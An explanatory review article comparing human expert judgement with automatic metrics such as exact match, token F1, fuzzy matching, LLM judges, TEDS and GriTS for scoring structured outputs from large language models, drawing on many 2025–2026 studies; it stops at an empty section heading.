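# Human expert judgement versus automatic metrics for evaluating structured outputs from large language models

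## What structured outputs are and how they are judged

A structured output is a response from a large language model that must follow a fixed form, such as a record with named fields, a table, a database query, a computer program or a statement in a formal mathematical language. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Companies use structured outputs to read invoices, fill in medical records and place orders, and often another program acts on the response before anyone has looked at it.

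Automatic metrics or human experts can judge whether structured outputs are correct. An automatic metric scores each output by a fixed procedure, such as comparing it with a known answer or running it. An expert in the subject reads the output and passes or fails it. Metrics cost very little per output, and most give the same score when rerun on the same output, whereas experts are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Most published comparisons of models rely on metrics, so it matters how often a metric's result would differ from an expert's verdict on the same output, and which would be right.

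### Validity and correctness

An output is valid when it obeys the rules of its form: it parses, fits its schema, runs or compiles. It is correct when it says or does what the task asked for. A small example shows how far apart the two can be. JSON is a plain-text format that stores data as named fields, and a JSON schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each one holds. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, describe a model that had to extract a product's target market from the transcript of a meeting. It returned a record containing this field:

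```
{"target_market_age": "25 to 35"}
```

The transcript gives the range as 15 to 35 years. The record parses, and the field has the right name and data type (text), so the record passes every check of form. But anyone who relied on the record would leave out customers aged 15 to 24.

Developers can now nearly guarantee validity. Anthropic's guide *Structured outputs* describes the usual technique, constrained decoding, in which software blocks the model from writing any piece of text that would break the schema. This does not ensure that the values are correct. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says that results "can still contain mistakes", and Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to plan for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

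*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct output using 300 invented restaurant orders, each paired with a correct record produced by hand-written rules. Four open-weight models converted the orders to JSON. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, produced valid records every time and exactly correct ones 81.3% of the time with the schema enforced (83.0% when the prompt only asked for JSON). Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, also reached 100% validity under enforcement, but only 2.0% of its records were correct, and in 41.7% of cases it accepted an order that the restaurant should not have carried out. Enforcement raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity from 68.7% to 100%, but its correctness rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When one customer asked for no dairy but also for cheese sauce on the fries, the fourth model, Qwen3, added the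 cheese sauce to the order.

Li's test is strict, since it counts a record that omits a default size as wrong, and stronger models would presumably do better. But the size of the gap matters less here than the fact that fixing validity barely changed it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this gap the wrong-valid-schema rate, the share of outputs that fit their schema but fail a check of the answer. That rate is 18.7% for GPT-OSS 120B with the schema enforced.

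### Automatic checks of correctness

Most checks of correctness compare the output with a gold reference, a human-made answer. The simplest check is exact match. Singh and colleagues compare each value in a record with the reference and report the fraction that are identical. A model that writes "USA" where the reference has "United States" gets no credit for that field, and a list with the right items in the wrong order gets no credit either.

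Graded similarity gives partial credit. A common version, token F1, takes the share of the output's words that occur in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's words that occur in the output (recall), and combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The age range above shares "to" and "35" with the reference "15 to 35 years", so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/4 and its F1 is about 0.57, even though the range is wrong. "USA" is correct but scores zero because it shares no word with the reference "United States".

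Execution-based checks judge an output by its behaviour instead of its wording. For a database query, the checker runs the query and compares the rows it returns with those from a reference query. For a program, it runs tests that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Two programs with no lines in common can therefore both pass. However, these checks cover only the data and inputs that someone thought to include.

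Compilation checks whether the formal text obeys the rules of its language. For ordinary code, this establishes little beyond validity. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, it establishes much more, because a proof compiles only if every step follows from the ones before. But Lean cannot establish that the theorem in the file is the one the mathematician intended.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or accept another model's output. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard setup with a reference, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the judge to accept a candidate only if the final answer is "semantically equivalent" to the reference, ignore the reasoning, use no outside knowledge and finish with True or False.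 Such a judge should accept "USA". A judge without a reference relies on the task and the output, and sometimes the source document.

Judges are much more accurate when they can see the source material as well as the output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they did not settle the matter, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no fault with it in three separate runs, but the same judge flagged the error when it also saw the passages. On a public benchmark, adding the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. (Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty outputs a judge flags and the share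 of sound ones it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.) The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it was still less accurate than the cheapest judge with it.

A reference answer helps less reliably. Kumar and colleagues found that it helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a judge with a reference and no source did no better than one with neither (0.552 against 0.565), and adding a reference to the source removed most of the precision gained from the source. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that pasting a reference into the prompt brings only modest gains unless the prompt also explains how to use it.

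### Expert review

An expert here is someone with the knowledge needed to make the particular judgement. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods, recommends choosing evaluators according to the question. Clinicians should judge clinical safety because other readers miss subtle and dangerous errors, while ordinary users may be better judges of satisfaction with a product. The review also argues that disagreement among experts is often more informative than agreement among people who cannot see the distinctions that matter.

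In a careful review, raters are blinded to one another's verdicts and the metric's, and preferably to which system wrote each output. *Tiny Moves* (2026) followed this rule when it checked an LLM judge against two people. Both people received the same prompt as the judge, and the study counted an error only where both had marked one independently. This cautious standard will miss errors that only one of them catches.

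Raters also need a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. A rubric replaces one vague impression with several narrower judgements. Without one, it is hard to tell whether raters disagree because they were careless or because the question was ill-defined. Pass/fail scoring tends to produce agreement when the boundary is clear, but it doesn't record finer differences in quality. Scores from 1 to 5 do, but raters interpret the numbers differently. Some studies instead ask which of two outputs is better, which suits raters who have trouble applying an absolute scale.

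Any expert can make mistakes, so a good study has at least two people judge each output and then adjudicates, settling their disagreements by discussion or by bringing in another expert. Adjudication is not always appropriate. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping disagreement on matters of taste as part of the result, and treating it as a warning sign where the facts are checkable and the stakes are high, as with a wrong legal citation or a drug that a patient must not take.

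### Measuring agreement

When a metric and an expert judge the same output, they can part in two ways. A false accept is an output that the metric passes and the expert rejects. A false reject is one that the metric fails and the expert accepts. Suppose both have judged 100 outputs:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric passes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Metric fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
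| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 outputs, or 80%. That sounds respectable until one asks how much agreement two careless judges would reach. If the metric passed 85% of outputs at random and the expert passed 75% at random, both would pass 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of them and both would fail 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75%, so they would agree on 67.5% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

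kappa = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A metric that passed all 100 outputs regardless of their content would agree with this expert 75% of the time but have a kappa of 0. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports that two human raters agreed on 70% of a model's answers to open-ended mathematics questions with a kappa of 0.00, and attributes this to imbalanced categories.

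Kappa weights false accepts and false rejects equally, but one may matter more to a user than the other. The metric in the table accepts 15 of the 25 outputs that the expert rejects (60%) but rejects only 5 of the 75 that the expert accepts. Other checks mostly err by rejecting good outputs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on a set of legal questions and found 88.3% agreement, 0.9% false accepts and 10.8% false rejects, partly because the judge marked down answers that were accurate but underspecified. That judge is much safer than the metric in the table for someone who will act on the accepted answers, but it understates a model's quality for a developer trying to estimate it.

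Kappa also doesn't distinguish unrelated errors from repeated ones. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues that kappa and related measures correct for random agreement, whereas machines tend to repeat the same mistake. The 15 false accepts in the table could be 15 unrelated oversights or one kind of error that the metric always misses, and kappa would be 0.38 either way. Someone would have to read the outputs to find out which.

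Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for both categories and graded scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.36 among three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council who graded the same 15 essay answers. Disagreement that large limits how well any metric can be shown to match the examiners. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

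A metric can correlate highly with expert judgement and still give many wrong verdicts, because researchers often compute the correlation over the average scores of whole models. For example, if an expert passes 75, 65 and 55 outputs from three models with 100 outputs each, and the metric passes 85, 75 and 65, the two sets of totals correlate perfectly and rank the models in the same order. Yet the metric could have made 15 false accepts and 5 false rejects for each model, as in the table, so that one verdict in five is wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns against relying on system-level comparisons alone for this reason. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and LLM judges rate 300 samples of model behaviour. Their scores on single samples correlated between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait, and averaging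 the scores for each of the 25 models raised the agreement substantially. Averages are good enough for ranking models, but they are of little help in deciding whether to use a particular record.

An agreement figure also depends on which humans supplied the verdicts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had all scored. The same LLM judge correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being scored, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A judge 64 times larger agreed far better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not guessing, since each of them correlated above 0.6 with the rest of the crowd. However, their scores varied with the news article and hardly at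 all with the system that had written the summary, and an evaluation of systems needs to measure differences between systems.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report (2026)* found a similar split with two other judges on three of four criteria. On the fourth, fluency, neither the judges nor the crowd agreed with the experts.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They scored in two rounds and saw one another's marks before the second, and their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71, which illustrates why blinding matters. Summaries are also prose, whose quality is more a matter of opinion than that of a data record. Still, a claim of agreement with humans means little unless we know who the humans were and how they worked.

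### Evaluation practice from 2020 to 2025

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers use these methods in natural language generation (NLG). It uses several language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences, then analyses the 3,334 papers that dealt with the 30 most common tasks of producing ordinary prose. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%.

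LLM judges do not seem to have simply replaced human evaluation. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. However, only 254 of the 679 papers that used LLM judges compared the judges' verdicts with human ones, and those 254 make up under 8% of all the papers in the analysis. Where comparisons existed, the judges' verdicts correlated moderately well with human ones on overall quality, but much less well on particular qualities such as fluency and coherence, for which the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower.

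Older metrics are still widely used. BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference, appeared in over 80% of the machine translation papers. Authors seldom explain what such a metric is meant to capture. Two annotators checked 183 uses of metrics in a sample of 50 papers and found a stated purpose for between 28% and 36% of them, depending on the annotator. They agreed on 77.6% of their decisions (kappa 0.49), so even this fairly simple reading task produced disagreement.

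The review deliberately covers few structured outputs. Yang and colleagues excluded code generation, database queries and semantic parsing (translating sentences into a formal representation of their meaning) because execution or exact comparison can verify these outputs without any judgement of text quality. They still counted the metrics used in the excluded papers. Of the 41 papers on database queries, 46% reported execution accuracy and 32% reported exact-match accuracy. Of the 401 on code, 30% reported pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. By excluding these tasks, Yang and colleagues assume that running a structured output or matching it to a reference is enough to determine whether it is correct.

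## Data records extracted into fixed fields

In data extraction, a model reads a document, such as an invoice, a product listing or a doctor's note, and fills in named fields. People have usually filled in the same fields by hand for a sample of documents, so a program can compare the two versions value by value. Extraction should suit this kind of comparison at least as well as any other task, because the answer is normally in the document and is often a single word or number.

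### How the Structured Output Benchmark scores a record

The Structured Output Benchmark of Singh and colleagues, the source of the age-range example above, tests 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about PDF documents and 115 about meetings. Each question comes with a schema and a reference record. The models always receive a text transcript, so the scores do not depend on how well the models read images or recognise speech.

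Scoring begins with the JSON pass check, in which a script tests whether the response parses, has an object or list at the top level, and fits the schema. A response that fails any of these tests also gets zero for its values. The script then breaks a passing response into leaves, which are single values with addresses such as `directors[0].nationality`. Value accuracy, the main metric, is the share of the reference's leaves that have an exact match at the same address in the response. A second metric, faithfulness, averages token F1 across the leaves, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Despite its name, it compares the response with the reference, not the source document.

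One of the benchmark's worked examples has three leaves:

```
Reference: {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American", "is_alive": false}
Response:  {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "United States", "is_alive": false}
```

The response passes the JSON check. Two of its three leaves match the reference exactly, so its value accuracy is 0.67. Its faithfulness is also 0.67 because the nationality gets a token F1 of zero, although most readers would call the record correct.

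The Wikipedia questions have an additional rule. If the addresses in the response match those in the reference with an F1 below 0.95, all the values score zero. Suppose the reference lists four directors, each with a name and a nationality, and the response gives three of them perfectly. It has six of the eight leaves, an F1 of 0.86, so it scores 0 instead of 0.75.

The table shows the model with the best value accuracy on each kind of source. The figures are averages weighted toward records with complicated schemas.

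| Source | Best model | Value accuracy | JSON pass rate | Wholly identical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| PDF documents | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 passed the JSON check on 99.9% of the Wikipedia questions, but only 82.5% of its values and 48.6% of its whole records matched the reference exactly. Across all three sources, the gap between pass rate and value accuracy was mostly 15 to 25 percentage points.

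The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap. The top three models on Wikipedia passages score within half a point of one another, and Singh and colleagues estimate from samples that about 3% of the reference records for those passages contained an error. One of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, also shares its name with the domain of the authors' email addresses.

### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

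Singh and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of wrong values, but some of the failed leaves they print are correct. In the age-range case the model got a number wrong. In two other cases it left the prefix "ISBN:" off an ISBN and wrote "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", and an expert would accept both answers. The true accuracy on Wikipedia passages is therefore probably higher than 83%, but the paper does not estimate how many failures are of each kind, so the size of the difference is unknown.

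Exact match makes little sense for the meetings. One reference record gives a participant's task as "Write baseline for prototype", and a model that described the same task in other words would get no credit. Gemini 2.5 Flash's faithfulness score on the meetings was 0.46, nearly twice its value accuracy, which suggests that many of its failures were partly right.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, measured how much the scoring rule matters for product listings. In their example, the dataset labels a bottle of water "Fiji". A model that answers "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" fails exact match, although the longer name comes straight from the product text.

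Dwivedi and Soni drew 200 products from MAVE, a public dataset of 2.2 million, with 40 each from electronics, clothing, home, sports and food. Two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each product's brand, colour, size and material using four prompts: a bare instruction, one with three solved examples, one with an explicit schema and one with a definition of each attribute. This produced 6,400 predictions (200 products × 4 attributes × 2 models × 4 prompts), and Dwivedi and Soni scored each one twice.

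The first scoring rule was exact match, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. The second was fuzzy matching, which compares the shorter text with the most similar stretch of the longer one and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counted as a match. F1 was then computed over fields instead of words. Precision is the share of the model's values that match the label, and recall is the share of labelled values that the model matched.

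| | Exact match | Fuzzy match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.109 |

Changing the matching rule moved the score by up to 0.121. Under fuzzy matching, changing the model moved it by 0.005, and changing the prompt moved it by at most 0.024. The paper's abstract says the matching rule had about five times the effect of the model, but the ratio from these figures is about 23. Anyone who compared a published exact-match score with a fuzzy score from another paper would therefore learn almost nothing about the models.

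The ratio of 23 would not hold in general, because both models come from the same cheap tier and a weak model and a strong one would differ by more. Even between these two models, the gap was 0.017 under exact match. Scores also varied far more by attribute than by matching rule. Fuzzy F1 was 1.00 for brand and about 0.40 for material, which product descriptions often leave out.

Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Gemini's exact-match score from 0.493 to 0.556 but its fuzzy score only from 0.618 to 0.639. Presumably the examples mostly showed the model how short the labels tend to be, so the exact-match score may partly reflect whether the model's answers were as short as the labels.

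Dwivedi and Soni also audited the labels. Of the 6,400 predictions, 3,172 failed exact match, and 737 of those (23.2%) passed fuzzy matching. They call this a 23.2% noise rate in the reference data, which is misleading because the labels can be correct and the exact-match rule too strict. For example, "Queen" and "Queen size" are both acceptable as the size of a bed. A real reference error, such as a blank label for a material that the text states, fails under both rules, because fuzzy matching never accepts a value where the label is blank. Any such errors are among the other 2,435 failures, which the audit did not examine.

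The evidence that the 737 extra passes were correct is also weak. The authors inspected 50 of them, which they describe as representative, and judged all 50 correct. They also cite a kappa of 0.769 between the two rules, but any answer that passes exact match also passes fuzzy matching, so this kappa depends only on the two pass rates and is not evidence that the extra passes were correct.

Some of them may not have been. The table applies the three kinds of rule to answers already discussed.

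| Reference | Model's answer | Right in substance? | Exact match | Token F1 | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Fiji Natural Artesian Water | Yes | Fail | 0.40 | 100, pass |
| American | United States | Yes | Fail | 0 | Fail |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | No | Fail | 0.57 | 87.5, pass |

The wrong age range gets a higher token F1 than either right answer, and it passes the fuzzy test because it differs from the reference by only one digit. String similarity is a poor measure of correctness for fields where changing one character can change the meaning.

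Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, met the same problem at the German central bank, which must check whether the bonds that banks offer as collateral meet its rules. Their fuzzy matcher gave USD 10.000,00 and USD 100.000,00 (German notation for 10,000 and 100,000) a high similarity score, although the second amount is ten times the first. An LLM judge scored the extracted values lower than the fuzzy matcher did only for the principal amount, the one mainly numeric field. This is consistent with the suspicion that fuzzy matching had been accepting wrong amounts.

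The judge could also match "subordinated" with its German equivalent "nachrangig", which no string comparison would. But Hamotskyi and colleagues only spot-checked its judgements and had no human labels to test them against.

Checking only final decisions can miss errors in the extracted fields. For example, a bond qualifies only if its principal amount is fixed. A model that extracts the wrong amount will still reach the right decision, as long as the wrong amount is fixed too.

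### Entities and relations

Some extraction tasks require the model to find every entity of certain types in a text, and every relation between two entities, rather than fill in a fixed list of fields. The model writes each relation as a triple, such as (Toulouse substation, has nominal voltage, 225 kV). Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text*, tested eight models on 80 incident reports from France's electricity grid.

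Under strict matching, an entity counts as correct only if it has the right type and the same start and end positions as the annotator's. Partial matching accepts a substantial overlap. A relation counts only if both entities and the relation between them are identical to the reference. The study also adds an approximate score that tolerates differences of under 5% in the text.

With a bare prompt, the best model scored 0.49 on strict entity matching and 0.58 on partial matching. For Gemma 3, switching from strict to partial matching raised the score from 0.42 to 0.51. Adding a short definition of each entity type to the prompt raised its strict score to 0.57. So a good part of the original error came from conventions that the annotators knew and the first prompt had left out.

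Annotators do not always share those conventions either. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of extraction from medical papers, reports that annotators often disagreed about the length of the phrase to mark. It gives an example of a sentence with two different annotations that could both be correct. If one of them were the reference, strict matching would mark a model wrong for producing the other.

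Experts can avoid the problem by judging the triples without a reference. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two annotators with doctoral-level training in medicine and computer science rate 2,767 triples that a model had extracted from 1,000 medical abstracts. The ratings were on a four-point scale from correct to incorrect, and the top two counted as valid. Each expert rated more than 86% of the triples valid. Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, rated 85% and 88% of a larger sample valid.

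Zhang and colleagues report that the judges reached precision, recall and F1 of about 95% against the experts. That F1 is only slightly higher than the 92% or so that a judge would get by accepting every triple, with 86% precision and 100% recall. The kappas are more informative, and were above 0.6 for most pairs of raters, human or machine. These figures don't measure how many relations the model missed, because the experts saw only the triples it had produced.

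### Strict, medium and lenient matching

Researchers who combine the results of many studies need records with several linked fields: who the participants were, how many there were, which variables the study related and how strongly. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 52 papers from five disciplines. They scored the extracted records at three levels of strictness instead of choosing between exact and fuzzy matching.

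Strict matching accepts only an answer equivalent to the reference. Medium matching also accepts one that adds detail, such as "children aged 5–18 years" where the reference has "children". Lenient matching also accepts one that omits detail. An LLM judge decides which case applies, so "BMI" and "body mass index" count as the same. A record passes only if every field passes. Each extracted record can match only one reference record from the same paper, so a model cannot earn extra credit by listing one finding several times.

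| What the model had to extract | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One descriptive field, such as the population | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Linked descriptive fields, such as population and sample size | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| One analytical field, such as a variable | 56.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Linked analytical fields, such as two variables and their effect size | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |

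(The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over all five models.)

Tan and colleagues conclude that models find single fields much more easily than they link several. For descriptive fields, the size of this gap depends heavily on how strictly answers are matched. The drop from one field to several is 23 points under medium matching, which they use for their main results, but only 7 under lenient matching. Much of the apparent failure to link fields came from models describing them at a different level of detail from the annotator.

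The drop appears at every level of strictness for analytical fields, so the conclusion looks sound for them. Strictness made no difference to questions with one exact answer, such as how many different variables a set of papers had studied. Models correctly answered 2.3% of the analytical questions of this kind and 39.0% of the descriptive ones.

Whether a partly correct answer should count as correct depends on how it will be used. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic papers, found that most faulty answers were partly correct, typically because they left out a minor detail such as the range around an average. A reader who wants the gist can accept such an answer, but someone pooling the results statistically may need the missing range.

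Tan and colleagues checked their judge because all their scores depend on it. They sampled 100 of its decisions, 25 for each of its four verdicts (equivalent, more detailed, less detailed, no match). Two people with graduate training in computational linguistics labelled the same pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. They agreed on 93 pairs (kappa 0.906), and the judge gave the same verdict as they did on 85% of those 93 (kappa 0.80).

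The 85% excludes the other seven pairs, which people found hardest. The judge matched the people on about 79 of the 93 pairs they agreed on. On each of the seven disputed pairs, the two people gave different verdicts, so the judge could agree with at most one of them. Its average agreement with a single person over all 100 pairs is therefore between about 79% and 82.5%. This range, rather than the 85%, can be compared directly with the two people's 93% agreement with each other, because both cover all 100 pairs.

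The loss is small here only because the people seldom disagreed. If they had agreed on just 70 pairs, a judge with the same 85% score would have agreed with a single person between 60% and 75% of the time.

The sample also contains equal numbers of each of the four verdicts. Some verdicts are surely more common than others in the full set of decisions, so the judge's overall error rate could be higher or lower than in the sample. The check covers only the matching. The first author alone wrote all the reference records and then checked them, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the reference itself untested.

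### When experts re-examine the human answers

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, tested the human answers they used as a reference. Two health professionals independently read the abstracts of 1,020 clinical trials in rheumatology and recorded whether the treatment was a drug and how many patients took part. A third settled disagreements. Eight small open models did the same task. Wherever at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer checked the abstract again.

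The reviewer changed the human answer in 38 of the 88 disputes between the models and the humans on the drug question (43%) and upheld it in 50. On the number of patients, the reviewer decided 18 of 45 disputes (40%) for the models and 27 for the humans. The models were therefore wrong somewhat more often than the humans in these disputes, but an automatic metric would have counted all 133 against the models, including the 56 in which they were right.

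Several models agreed in these disputes, and a single model would have done worse. Each small model answered roughly 90% of the drug questions correctly and made around 100 errors, compared with 38 in the human reference.

Individual reviewers were 23 points less accurate when an abstract gave the number of patients only by treatment group, so that they had to add the groups up. Adjudication corrected most of these errors, but the final reference was still only 97% correct on those abstracts, compared with 99.9% on the rest. On the drug question, 37 of the 38 corrections changed "drug" to "not a drug", which looks more like a shared misreading of the definition than random slips.

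The fourth reviewer could read the models' explanations, which may have biased the decisions in the models' favour. Blinding would remove that doubt, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) and *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* both used blinded adjudicators. Blinding would not help with abstracts where the models and the humans made the same mistake, because those were never sent for review.

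A model and a human annotator can give different answers that are both correct. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* compared a model with human annotators on the settings of brain scanners. In the study's preprint, the researchers reviewed all 35 mismatches and decided that 17 of the model's answers could count as correct. In one case, the model gave a magnet strength of 2.89 tesla and the annotator wrote 3, but the source paper gave both figures. The other 16 came from papers that described the scan's voxels as 1 mm³ cubes, which the model wrote out as 1 mm in each of three directions. Counting all 17 as correct raised the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 97.7%.

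Human errors are plainer in clinical records. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the routine data used as the reference for cancer patients was wrong. The model matched the routine data 83.8% of the time. If it extracted the correct values where the routine data was wrong, those cases would account for nearly half of its apparent errors.

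In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a model used hospital notes to identify patients who lived in nursing homes and similar places. At one hospital, the model included 35 patients whom reviewers had apparently ruled out, and the reviewers turned out to be wrong about all 35. At another, the model wrongly included 21 patients, six of whom lived in retirement housing for independent people.

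That last error is about what counts as a care facility, and people have trouble with definitions too. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* checked whether papers followed practices such as sharing their data. Two trained evaluators labelled each paper and an expert settled disagreements, but the researchers still corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited. Most of the disagreements were over what should count as sharing.

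How far to trust a human reference therefore depends on how people made it. The same paper cites a review that found error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracted the data. In the brain-scanner study, the graduate students who did the first pass were 94.2% accurate, slightly below the model, but the full human process, with several rounds of review, reached 99.6%. A model that disagrees with a single annotator may well be right, but it is usually wrong when several people have checked the reference.

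Models and human reviewers also miss different things. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model found 41 survival events in the records of breast cancer patients where manual review had found 11, perhaps because reviewers tired of searching long files. But the model left the cancer stage blank in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the reviewers. Staging requires combining several findings, whereas a death may appear in a single line on any page.

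In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers used a model to check records that people had already extracted for a review. The model found no major errors and few minor ones. It also proposed 38 additional excerpts for the key findings, and the researchers thought eight of them might add something. Four other excerpts did not belong to the document.

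## Tables extracted from PDF documents

Each value in a data record has a field name, so a program can easily tell which values to compare. A value in a table gets its meaning from the headings of its row and column, but a PDF usually records only where the characters sit on the page. A parser has to work out the rows, columns and merged cells, and write the table in a machine-readable format such as HTML. Many parsers are now language models that work from an image of the page.

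The two standard metrics for extracted tables, TEDS and GriTS, align each table with its gold reference before comparing them and give partial credit. Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, explain that researchers have mostly avoided counting only exact matches because reference tables contain errors and ambiguities, and partial credit makes a score less sensitive to them. Alignment is needed because comparing cells by their absolute position works poorly when one wrongly split cell can shift every later cell.

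### How TEDS and GriTS score a table

Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced TEDS, which stands for tree-edit-distance-based similarity. It treats an HTML table as a tree. The table itself is the root, the header and body sections branch off it, the rows branch off the sections, and the cells are the leaves. All of these are nodes. A program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns the parser's tree into the reference tree. Adding or removing a node costs 1, and so does changing the type of a node or the number of rows or columns that a cell spans. Changing the text of a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on the share of its characters that must change. The score is:

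TEDS = 1 − (total cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

An invented example table has six columns, two header rows and four body rows. Some cells span two rows or two columns, so there are 8 header cells and 23 body cells. The tree has 40 nodes, which are these cells, the six rows, the two sections and the table itself. The table below compares two changes that a parser might make.

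| Parser's change | Edit cost | TEDS | GriTS (content) | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 112 instead of 1.12 | 1 character of 4 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.25/40 ≈ 0.99 | over 0.99 | The value is 100 times too large |
| Gives the 8 header cells the HTML tag for ordinary cells | 8 × 1 = 8 | 1 − 8/40 = 0.80 | 1.00 | None, since they are still in the header section |

If all 23 body cells held numbers like 1.12 and lost their decimal points, the tree edit distance would be 5.75 and TEDS would be 0.86. That table would have no usable numbers, but it would still score higher than one whose only errors were in its header tags.

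Evaluators can avoid the tag problem by standardising the HTML before scoring. Zhong and colleagues gave header cells the same tag as ordinary cells throughout their dataset, and *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (Soric, Gracianne and colleagues, 2026) reduces every table to the same three tags. Neither step increases the penalty for a lost decimal point.

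Zhong and colleagues intended TEDS to be lenient about characters. To demonstrate this, they replaced about 10% of the characters in a small table of measurements. At least six of its sixteen numbers then had a letter in place of a digit, as in "1a.07" for 10.07, yet TEDS was still 93.2%. An older metric, which required neighbouring cells to match exactly, fell to 19.1%, which they considered an overreaction. Their view is reasonable for measuring how well a system reads characters, but not when the numbers need to be correct.

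GriTS, short for grid table similarity, does without the tree. Smock and colleagues treat a table as a grid and repeat the text of a merged cell in every position it covers. A program picks the rows and columns from each grid that match best, in order, so a missing row does not throw off the rows below it. It then adds up the similarity of the matched cells:

GriTS = 2 × (total similarity of the matched cells) / (cells in one grid + cells in the other)

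One version of GriTS compares the text of the cells, another compares how they span rows and columns, and a third compares their location on the page. In the example, the lost decimal point removes at most a quarter of the credit for one of the 36 cells. *PubTables-v2* (2025) points out that GriTS, unlike TEDS, ignores header tags. GriTS therefore removes the penalty for the harmless difference in header tags, but the penalty for the harmful decimal error is still small.

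### How well the scores match human ratings

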